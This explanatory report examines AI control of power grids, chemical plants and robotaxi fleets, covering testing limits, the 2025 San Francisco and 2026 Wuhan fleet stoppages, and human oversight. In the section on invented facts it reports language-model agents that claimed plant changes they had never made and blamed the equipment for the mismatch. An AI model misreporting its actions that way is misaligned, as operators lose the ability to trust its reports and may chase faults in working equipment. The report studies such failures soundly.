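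Language models show a similar sensitivity to how people present information. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) placed several models above the ordinary control loops of a simulated chemical plant. The model received a summary of the plant's state at each alarm and at regular intervals. It could then change targets within limits, switch on prepared protective controls, do nothing or order a shutdown.

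One scenario called for a different grade of product. The summary listed the target beside the measured value, but in all three runs the model took no action, and the product settled 13.6 mole per cent from its target. Both numbers were already in the summary, but when Alhazmi added the difference between them, the model corrected the grade to within 0.2 mole per cent in all three runs.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, gave four language models a written description of a real air-handling plant at a Korean research institute. They scored the models on nine tasks taken from the plant's records, where a complete answer scored 1. When they shuffled the sentences of the description without removing any facts, the average score fell from 0.777 to 0.685.

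The plant can change while the controller stays the same. Pumps wear, pipes narrow with deposits, and a new housing estate shifts the evening peak in demand. CISA and its partners call the resulting loss of accuracy "model drift". The controller's actions may suit the plant a little less each month without any single fault that an operator could point to.

Retraining, the obvious remedy, can give misleading results when the sample is small. Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared two sets of power lines to keep disconnected, using 10 scenarios each time. In one phase of the competition, the alternative set led by 16.5 points and the controller adopted it, but the controller's score on 208 unseen scenarios rose by only 0.78, which is within the noise. In the next phase, the same set trailed by 4.2 points. A utility that retrained its controller on a few recent weeks of data could likewise replace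 a sound policy because of chance variation.

A language model also has to read about the plant to keep up with it. Joo and Kim's models could search a journal of past incidents, but in one test they called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. On one task, moving the relevant lesson from the model's instructions to the journal lowered the score from 0.885 to 0.642.

### Invented facts and varying answers

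Language models can also report things that never happened. Joo and Kim let agents change settings on the live plant in 14 runs, and in 12 of them the agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target range. But in at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, while its messages described five changes and gave confirming readings for four. Twice it read that the setting had not moved, and it attributed the discrepancy to the plant. An operator who trusted its messages would have looked for a fault in working equipment.

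The rate of such errors depended on the model. With the open model GLM-5.2, 24 to 68 per cent of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence the agent had at that point. The share was 4 to 19 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took readings from the plant before every answer. A separate safety program refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a setting the agents were not permitted to change in that run. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setting they could change, so these refusals partly reflect the test's design.

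The same problem appears in grid work. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected a language model to a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. When the model wrote its own figures, the simulation supported the numbers in only 39.2 per cent of its answers. To remedy this, they used a separate program that inserts every number directly from the simulation's results.

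An unfounded "all clear" is especially dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to look again. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) defines a false-safe conclusion as a claim, unsupported by calculations, that an unsafe grid is secure. In its pilot, agents must find the worst of 1,035 possible double outages with only 80 checks. Each agent then lists up to 20 of the cases it checked, and every dangerous outage missing from that list counts as false-safe. Because 52 outages are dangerous, even a perfect agent would leave out 32, or about 62 per cent. The score can be used to rank agents, but not to estimate how often they would mislead an operator.

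Answers also vary between runs. On one of Joo and Kim's diagnosis tasks, the same instructions produced scores of 0.745 in one batch of trials and 0.571 in another. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), in which a language model set the power of two small heaters, reports variable delays and low reproducibility in its first trials. It attributes the low reproducibility to the surroundings, so the result is weak evidence about the model itself. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology (OT).

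Research on language models for water networks is less advanced. *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (2025) studies models that write and run simulations of pipe networks, not models that operate pumps. It says the models are limited by how little of this specialised simulation code their training data contains.

### Several controllers acting on one grid

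Suppose n battery controllers on one grid measure the same shortage of power, e, and each adds a fraction k of it without allowing for the others. After one step, the remaining shortage is:

e′ = (1 − nk) × e

Suppose there is a shortage of 100 MW, and each controller corrects a fraction k = 0.8 of any imbalance at each step, without allowing for what the others do. One controller reduces the shortage to 20 MW, then to 4 MW. Two controllers overshoot to a surplus of 60 MW, but the swings die away. With three, the shortage becomes a surplus of 140 MW, then a shortage of 196 MW, and the swings grow until protection equipment disconnects something, although none of the three owners would find anything wrong with their own device. With n controllers, the swings grow when nk exceeds 2.

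This problem can occur without AI. Engineers have long avoided it in power stations by giving each governor a fixed share of the correction. It is easier to overlook with a learned controller, because a policy trained alone in a simulator was not trained to divide the correction with other controllers, and engineers cannot read its share from a setting. CISA and its partners warn that AI may raise the risk of cascading failure by linking actions more tightly, but they cite no case of this happening.

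### Are learned controllers steadier than people or fixed rules?

Supporters of learned control can reply that the alternatives are erratic too. Operators tire and differ from shift to shift, and fixed rules fail in conditions their designers did not plan for. Alhazmi argues that experiments now contradict the view that language models are too random for use in or above a safety-critical control loop. Over 39 episodes of 48 hours each, a simulated chemical plant stayed within all safety limits in 24 with its basic control loops alone, and in all 39 when the main language model supervised them. Across four model configurations, only 3 of 156 episodes ended in an emergency shutdown. In another simulated chemical plant, *OperAItor* (2026) reports that agents based on three small language models reduced plant stops from 18 to between 5 and 8.

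AI's advantage over fixed rules shrinks when the rules are good. A controller that engineers had designed for Alhazmi's plant also stayed within limits in all 39 episodes, as did a simple table of rules with the same information and permitted actions. The language model was better at diagnosis. It named the cause in all 15 of the most dangerous episodes, while the table named it in 2. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components at three points in their controller for the simulated grid and found no detectable benefit.

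Conventional software can also do worse than taking no action. One of the optimisation programs they used completed only 70 of 764 runs by itself, compared with 152 when no action was taken. The same program helped inside the full controller, where a simulation tests each proposal first, and removing it reduced completed runs from 706 to 631. Alhazmi, by contrast, removed the checks on the main model's proposals and still recorded 39 successes out of 39. This may be because Alhazmi's plant permitted only a narrow range of actions from the start.

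The language models were least steady when no intervention was needed. They intervened in 42 of 60 episodes that the basic loops could have handled alone. In 41 of those episodes, the intervention had no serious effect. In the other, GLM-5.2 misclassified a passing variation in the feed as a compound fault, and its corrections drained a vessel until the plant shut down. It is unknown how often human operators would have made the same mistake, because Alhazmi did not test any, and the grid experiments compare programs only with other programs.

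## Unpredicted failures: what testing can and cannot reveal beforehand

A failure is unpredicted if the people responsible for a system did not foresee it, whether or not they could have. It is unforeseeable only if nobody could have foreseen it with reasonable effort, given what people knew at the time. People who missed a danger they could have found may have been negligent, but if nobody could have found it, they are responsible at most for how they responded once the failure began. A company therefore has a reason to call an accident unforeseeable, though courts apply their own tests and may disagree.

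Whether a failure could have been predicted depends on how precisely it is described. Nobody could have predicted that a San Francisco substation would catch fire on 20 December 2025, but it was much easier to predict that a large power cut would one day darken many of the city's traffic signals while robotaxis were on the streets. A failure can be foreseeable even if it is the first of its kind, as the overvoltage in the Iberian blackout arguably was.

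Almost any failure looks predictable once investigators know its cause. Warnings and near misses from before the failure are therefore better evidence of what people could have foreseen than explanations written afterwards.

### How much a record without failures proves

A controller that has never failed in tests may still fail in service. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that its clean record leaves plausible. Suppose that failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is:

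P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If a rate is so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, the record counts strongly against it. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as one in about 333 hours. The same rule applies to separate trials. The language model succeeded in all 39 episodes in Alhazmi's simulated plant, so its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 13 equally difficult episodes.

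To show that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. That is about 34 unit-years, such as one unit running for 34 years or 34 units running for one year. To show that it fails less than once in 100 million hours, they need about 34,000 unit-years.

These two rates mark the easiest and hardest targets in IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable equipment. The standard sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too high. For functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, the limit applies to dangerous failures per hour. For functions needed less often, it applies to the probability of failure when needed. The table also shows how much failure-free testing would be needed to demonstrate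 each limit by the 3/T rule.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour: fewer than | Testing needed | Failures per demand: fewer than | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 unit-years | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 unit-years | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 unit-years | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 unit-years | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

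The figures assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the engineers need over 50% more testing to reach the same bound. If they change the software to remove the fault, the earlier hours are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the previous version. An operator that retrains its AI controller every month would need to run more than 400 units to accumulate even the 34 unit-years for SIL 1 on one version.

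IEC 61508 requires more than testing for the higher safety integrity levels. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, from data on the components. For design faults, the standard prescribes methods of specification, review and testing that become stricter at each level. A trained policy that chooses a bad action has a design fault, so its failure rate cannot be calculated from component data. Methods that rely on engineers reading the program's logic are also much less useful when that logic consists of millions of learned numbers.

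A design fault causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, so the failure rate depends on how often the surroundings produce those conditions. If a controller always fails in a citywide blackout, and the city has one every ten years on average, a three-year trial has a 74 per cent chance of including no blackout. In that case, the controller would pass with a perfect record.

### What fleets, simulation and formal proof assume

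Companies can collect hours faster by running many units at once. A thousand cars reach 34 unit-years in under two weeks, but they would still need 34 years to reach 34,000. The Chinese company Baidu has one of the largest such records. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had covered more than 190 million kilometres with no safety driver aboard when many of them stopped in Wuhan in March 2026. At an assumed average of 20 kilometres an hour, that is 9.5 million hours. If no car had failed in that time, the record would have put a single car's failure rate below about one in 3 million hours, in the SIL 2 range.

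The calculation assumes that each hour driven by each car is a separate trial. But a thousand cars running for one hour provide only one hour of evidence about anything they all share, such as a control centre. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu launched Apollo Go in August 2021. That was about 55 months before the Wuhan stoppage. Even if the shared systems had run unchanged and without a fault all that time, the 3/T rule could not have ruled out failures of the whole fleet as often as about every 18 months.

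Simulation can supply events that a fleet seldom meets. An engineer can run a thousand different blackouts overnight without endangering anyone. But a simulation can reveal a failure only if someone has included its cause. A simulator with one car, a dark junction and an operator who always answers within seconds would show no problem, however many times the engineer ran it. A simulator's rules can also differ from the real world in ways that make the program look better than it is, as in the simulated grid where a controller avoided most attacks by keeping three lines disconnected.

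Formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody tried. Engineers state a property in exact terms, such as "two conflicting routes are never clear at once", and prove mathematically that the program always has it. Railway interlocking suits this method because its rules are few and precise. The method is much harder to apply to a large learned model, and it depends on engineers having stated the right property. Suppose a company proved that when its driverless cars ask a person for confirmation at an unlit traffic light, they never move until they receive it. The proof would still hold if hundreds of cars blocked the streets during a blackout while waiting for confirmation.

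### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

The substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its robotaxis operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can proceed safely, and waits for the answer. This worked without notable trouble for about five hours. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes a company statement that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At around 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power.

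At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5.46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. About nine minutes later, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. The streets did not clear at once, and the mayor kept texting for three hours.

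The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. That is fewer than one for every four dark signals the cars crossed. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. An unknown share had nothing to do with the signals, because the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. Waymo also says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

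The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. A summary of it by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops in the filing, not the number of cars. Staff or emergency crews had to move cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

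Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted at the hearing that the company had performed badly on this. The delays came on a day when dispatchers were busier than usual. Emergency calls to 911 rose by 40 per cent, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which relays an investigation of city records by the magazine Fast Company.

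Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in January Waymo's representative declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing it still withheld how long the cars had obstructed traffic and how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the backlog.

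### How a few extra requests stop a fleet

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose that 360 cars are moving through a district without power and each reaches a dark signal every two minutes, making 180 crossings a minute in total. If the cars ask for confirmation at one crossing in 20, the staff receive 9 requests a minute. The staff can answer 10 a minute, so the cars seldom wait long.

Now suppose that the number of moving cars rises to 440, and that new arrivals replace those that stop to wait. Requests rise to 11 a minute, one more than the staff can answer. If a is the number of requests a minute and c the number the staff can answer, a car that asks t minutes after the overload begins waits:

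W = (a − c) × t / c

After 20 minutes, 20 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach the front of the queue. After an hour, 60 are waiting and a new request takes six minutes. The 440 requests made between the twentieth minute and the end of the first hour each lead to a stop of at least two minutes. One more operator answering one request a minute would have prevented the backlog.

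Stopped cars can also create more requests by blocking others. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If every 50 waiting cars caused one extra request a minute, about 116 cars would be waiting after an hour instead of 60, and a car making a new request would wait nearly 12 minutes. Even without this effect, if requests fell back to 9 a minute after the first hour, the staff would need another hour to clear the 60 waiting cars.

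The rule to wait for an answer is safe for one car in light traffic. The car might lose half a minute at a junction, and waiting removes a small risk of a crash. The rule fails for a fleet because the cars share both the staff and the streets, so their delays have a common cause. Dozens of cars waiting in front of a fire station could block it. Testers would not discover the queue by sending one car through 10,000 dark junctions, because an operator would answer promptly each time.

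A time limit would stop the queue from holding a car indefinitely, but the designers would have to choose what the car does when the limit expires. Proceeding without an answer takes the risk that the request was meant to remove, and pulling over requires a free space at the kerb. Smith, a legal scholar who has long worked on automated driving, wants the industry's technical definitions to set a minimum standard for an acceptable stop. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably be classed as level 3 automation, which still needs a person to fall back on, instead of level 4, which does not.

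Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a company manager told the hearing the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals in a regionwide outage. In the invented example, if the 440 cars sent requests at one crossing in 100 instead of one in 20, they would send about 2 a minute. Waymo also installed an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

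A grid operator could create the same queue by requiring AI controllers at hundreds of battery sites to get approval from the control room before any unusual action. In a storm, most of the requests would arrive together, when the dispatchers were busiest.

### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Three months later, a robotaxi fleet in Wuhan stopped, this time without a blackout. At 8.57 p.m. on 31 March, police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said there were at least 100. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step into fast traffic. Police recorded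 no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

The cause is much less certain than in San Francisco. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which rules out very little. One passenger heard an automated message in the car that gave a "network issue" as the cause. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Zhu inferred this without access to Baidu's records.

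Later articles present it with more confidence. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 100 days after the stoppage, states without citing a source that a lost connection to the cloud triggered a rule to stop on the spot. City transport officials promised in April to publish their findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

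China suspended new robotaxi permits in April, before any cause was public. Three national bodies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new trials or expand to other cities. But Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện* reports that Baidu's rival Pony.ai grew from 1,446 cars at the end of March to 1,975 at the end of June, so either the freeze had gaps or companies still had unused permits.

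Sources told Bloomberg that the review ended in late June and that some cities gradually began issuing permits again (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, The Straits Times, 2026). By August, Apollo Go was carrying passengers again in outlying districts of Wuhan, away from the busiest streets.

China published a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving the same month. From 1 July 2027 it will require manufacturers to run simulation, field and road tests, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай представи стандарт за безопасност на системите за автономно шофиране*. According to 凤凰网, the final draft also addressed the suspected cause in Wuhan. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable manoeuvre using only its own systems. Testers can check this by cutting the link themselves instead of waiting millions of hours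 for the link to fail.

By contrast, California's regulator questioned Waymo and the city held a hearing, while Waymo resumed service in most of the city the day after the blackout. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, notes that the United States has no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles.

### Could anyone have foreseen the two stoppages?

Waymo told the regulator that the blackout was "a novel challenge", and in a statement three days after the event it called the challenge "unique", according to Smart Cities Dive. Smith describes the conditions as "unusual – but still foreseeable". Earlier warnings support his view. Before the commission approved Waymo's expansion, San Francisco's transport and fire chiefs had flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic, according to Fortune (2025). Smith and Matt Wansley had called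 for emergency plans that covered lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants before the blackout, and a federal advisory committee had recommended scenario planning for emergencies in late 2024.

Waymo could have predicted the backlog of help requests, even though it could not usefully have predicted the date or scale of the blackout. It knew the size of its fleet, how often its cars requested help and how many requests its staff could answer. With an estimate of how many signals a large power cut would darken, it could have compared demand with capacity on paper. In Waymo's defence, general warnings are common and rarely come with a probability. Its cars had also handled dark signals for most of the afternoon, which gave the company some reason to trust them.

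Wuhan is harder to judge because nobody has published the cause. eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* quotes Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, on the need to understand "entirely new types of risk". Human drivers don't fail by all stopping at once, but events in San Francisco had already shown by March 2026 that a whole fleet could. If a lost connection triggered the failure, Baidu could have foreseen it, since every operator of a wireless service has to expect interruptions. If an obscure software fault caused it, perhaps nobody could have predicted it. Baidu could still have asked what its cars would do, and how passengers would get out, if the whole fleet stopped for any reason.

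Engineers can prepare for that consequence without knowing the trigger, and the triggers have kept changing. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, several robotaxis stalled in San Francisco's traffic lanes, some reportedly with flat batteries, and tow trucks took hours to reach them through the congestion. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after cars blocked flooded streets. In May it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one made the opposite error and drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. San Francisco's transport agency has started to limit where the cars can go during large events, which keeps them from stalling in the restricted areas whatever the cause. For Fleet Week it barred them from much of the northern waterfront for three days, according to CBS News' *San Francisco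 cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

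## Whether human operators can catch the errors of an AI system

Utilities and regulators often accept AI control only if a human supervises it, reasoning that the person will catch the software's errors. CISA and its partners advise operators of essential utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act likewise requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

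To stop an AI system's error, the operator must notice it, understand it, have time to act, have the authority to act, and be able to run the plant without the AI. If each of these five conditions held 90 per cent of the time, independently, the operator would stop only 59 per cent of errors. In practice the conditions tend to fail together, because an emergency leaves less time, sets off more alarms and calls for unusual actions. Supervision that works well on ordinary days can therefore work badly in an emergency, when it matters most.

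### Noticing the error

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a task because they expect the computer to do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the computer. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm itself fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

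A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a water main starts to leak and the controller speeds up the pumps to hold the pressure. The pressure gauge looks normal until the pumps reach full speed, and by then the leak may be too large to manage. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor what they control for unusual changes, which here would mean an alarm on pump speed.

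The half-hour limit does not apply to every control room. Dispatchers on a busy grid do more than watch a screen, since they also take calls, plan outages and adjust output. But as AI takes over more of this routine work, their job becomes closer to pure monitoring.

People who look at the right screen may still believe the software over their own evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A dispatcher makes an error of commission by opening the wrong line on an AI system's advice, and an error of omission by overlooking an overload because no alert appeared.

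The strength of automation bias depends on who takes part and what they have at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that matched their own work.

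Professional background may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. In easy trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 61 per cent lower (95 per cent interval roughly 19 to 81 per cent). If the public followed wrong advice 30 per cent of the time, for example, cadets would follow it about 14 per cent of the time. The comparison adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds, but it cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection, and the task did not involve operating infrastructure such as a power grid.

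Regular practice at disagreeing with an AI system may also help operators catch its errors. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment in which 24 people each made 2,400 judgements about whether aircraft would come too close, either alone or with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. It concludes that people can gain accuracy from such advice while keeping misuse low. However, an aid that is wrong one time in ten keeps its users alert to errors in a way that a grid controller failing once a year does not.

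Rare errors create a statistical problem as well. If b is the share of the AI's actions that are bad, h the share of bad actions the operator objects to, and f the share of good actions the operator wrongly objects to, then the share of objections that are right is:

hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. An operator who objects to nine of the bad actions and only 2 per cent of the good ones raises about 209 objections, of which about one in 23 is right. After months of this, the operator could reasonably conclude that the AI is usually right when they disagree, and stop objecting. CISA and its partners ask operators to know how a system's rate of false alarms compares with its rate of real ones, and warn that false alarms distract people and can lead to further mistakes.

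### Understanding what has gone wrong

Bainbridge argues that if a computer decides faster and uses more variables than a person can, an operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the utility introduced the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, human judgement is also a poor test of its decisions. A learned policy is even harder to check because engineers cannot trace its decisions through rules they wrote. A language model can also give a false account of its own actions, as in Joo and Kim's experiment, where an agent described changes it had never made to an air-handling plant.

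*Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2026) describes a German experiment on how quickly people understand a railway problem when a system hands it over to them. The 160 participants, 28 of them working train drivers, used an online simulation of a remote control centre. Eight times, they received an alert to take over a train and then watched a ten-second video. They had to find the reason for the alert within the first five seconds, in the camera view, the train's readings or a notification window. On average they identified 5.3 of the eight reasons. The drivers did no better than the others, though the experiment included too few of them to rule out a modest advantage. Participants knew each time that something was wrong, but an operator supervising a faulty AI might not.

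DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's rail infrastructure, has introduced an AI dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB in four busy regions, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. The assistant combines optimisation with machine learning. It only advises dispatchers on how to resolve conflicts between trains, and it updates its recommendations every minute. A dispatcher who needs three minutes to check a recommendation cannot check every update. Zieger and Richta (2025), who work for the company, write that the assistant should help particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts, but dispatchers also have the least time to check its advice in those situations. Interlocking still prevents conflicting routes, so bad advice is more likely to cause delays than a collision.

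Hurried people may not always defer more to automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

### Three decisions and the time each allows

A supervisor can stop a harmful action only if the steps fit into the time available:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available)

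A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, even with nothing to interpret. In Britain in August 2019, protection relays cleared the lightning fault in under 0.1 seconds. Nobody can supervise an action that fast as it happens. People control it beforehand, by choosing and testing the relay's settings, and learn from it afterwards. Operators would be equally unable to supervise an AI system that tripped lines at that speed, even if its manual described a human in the loop.

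When an AI system recommends load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid, the dispatcher may or may not have time to check the recommendation. If the dispatcher takes 5 seconds to notice the message, 60 to understand it, 20 to decide and 15 to act, the response takes 100 seconds, which is longer than the Iberian grid took to collapse in 2025. But in Ohio in 2003, a dispatcher with working alarms would have had about an hour to approve or refuse a recommendation.

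| Decision | Time available | What a supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trip a faulty line | Under 0.1 seconds (Britain, 2019) | Set the rule beforehand and review the action afterwards |
| Shed load during a fast collapse | About 20 seconds between the first large loss and the next (Spain, 2025) | Set the rule beforehand; rarely, stop the action |
| Shed load to relieve overloaded lines | About an hour (Ohio, 2003) | Check, approve or refuse, if the alarms work |
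| Change tomorrow's schedule | Hours | Recalculate, consult colleagues and reject |

When a supervisor has little time to respond, the outcome depends more on the system's default than on the supervisor. If the AI must wait for approval and the answer comes too late, nobody disconnects the customers and the grid may collapse. If the AI acts unless someone objects, it disconnects them in the meantime, whether or not it should. In both cases the engineers made the decision when they chose the default, perhaps years earlier. Waiting for approval also caused trouble in San Francisco, where Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with requests from the company's cars.

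Bainbridge makes a similar distinction for industrial plants. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she says the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and should not be built if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, trained reflexes can give the operator some extra time, but only if the operator has often practised handling those failures on a realistic simulator.

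Operators can meaningfully supervise an AI system that plans a power grid's operation a day ahead, because they have hours to review its output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) cites one such tool, GridOptions, which proposes changes to the network's layout to relieve congestion the next day. But operators may still not check everything. A day's schedule for 300 generators in hourly steps contains 7,200 values, and at five seconds each a dispatcher would need ten hours to read them. A dispatcher who checks only the totals, the limits and the largest changes from the previous day could miss an error that leaves those looking normal.

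### Authority, and the skill to run the plant by hand

An operator who spots an error in time still needs a way to overrule the AI. A controller bought with AI built in may not offer one, so CISA and its partners advise utilities to agree with vendors on when certain AI features can be disabled, and to retain control over disabling them. Even a dispatcher who is allowed to overrule the AI may hesitate, because overriding good advice can cause a visible delay, while nobody sees the event that overriding bad advice prevents. Operators may also be blamed for errors they had no practical chance to correct.

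Operators who have the authority to override automation may also use it when they shouldn't. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She links this to the value people place on their skill and to their confidence that they can take over if they must.

That confidence becomes less justified without practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new target with few actions, whereas a novice makes the output swing around it. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people who learned it only in a classroom may never have been able to use it. She feared that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators,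 whom later generations could not replace. CISA and its partners repeat the warning for AI, but they don't measure how fast such skills decline in utilities.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from an AI system in seconds has no time to prepare this way.

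Researchers disagree about how much automation impairs professional operators. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their earlier analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they knew less about what was happening and performed worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They acknowledge that their analysis included few real operators in complex settings.

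Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. They found that awareness rose with more automation, and they found no loss of performance during failures. Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was a valve that did not close, while the automated procedure system kept working. A working assistant should help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the experiment did not test what happens when the assistant itself is wrong. They also point out that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. The objection about the valve is the most serious for AI supervision, but the experiment is still a good reason not to apply results from students and simple tasks directly to control rooms.

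Experiencing one automation failure may not restore operators' vigilance. General Aviation News (2009) quotes a researcher who ran an air traffic control experiment in which the automation failed in two successive scenarios. After the first failure, participants with more automation were still less aware of the situation and slower to detect the second failure.

### What has helped and what has backfired

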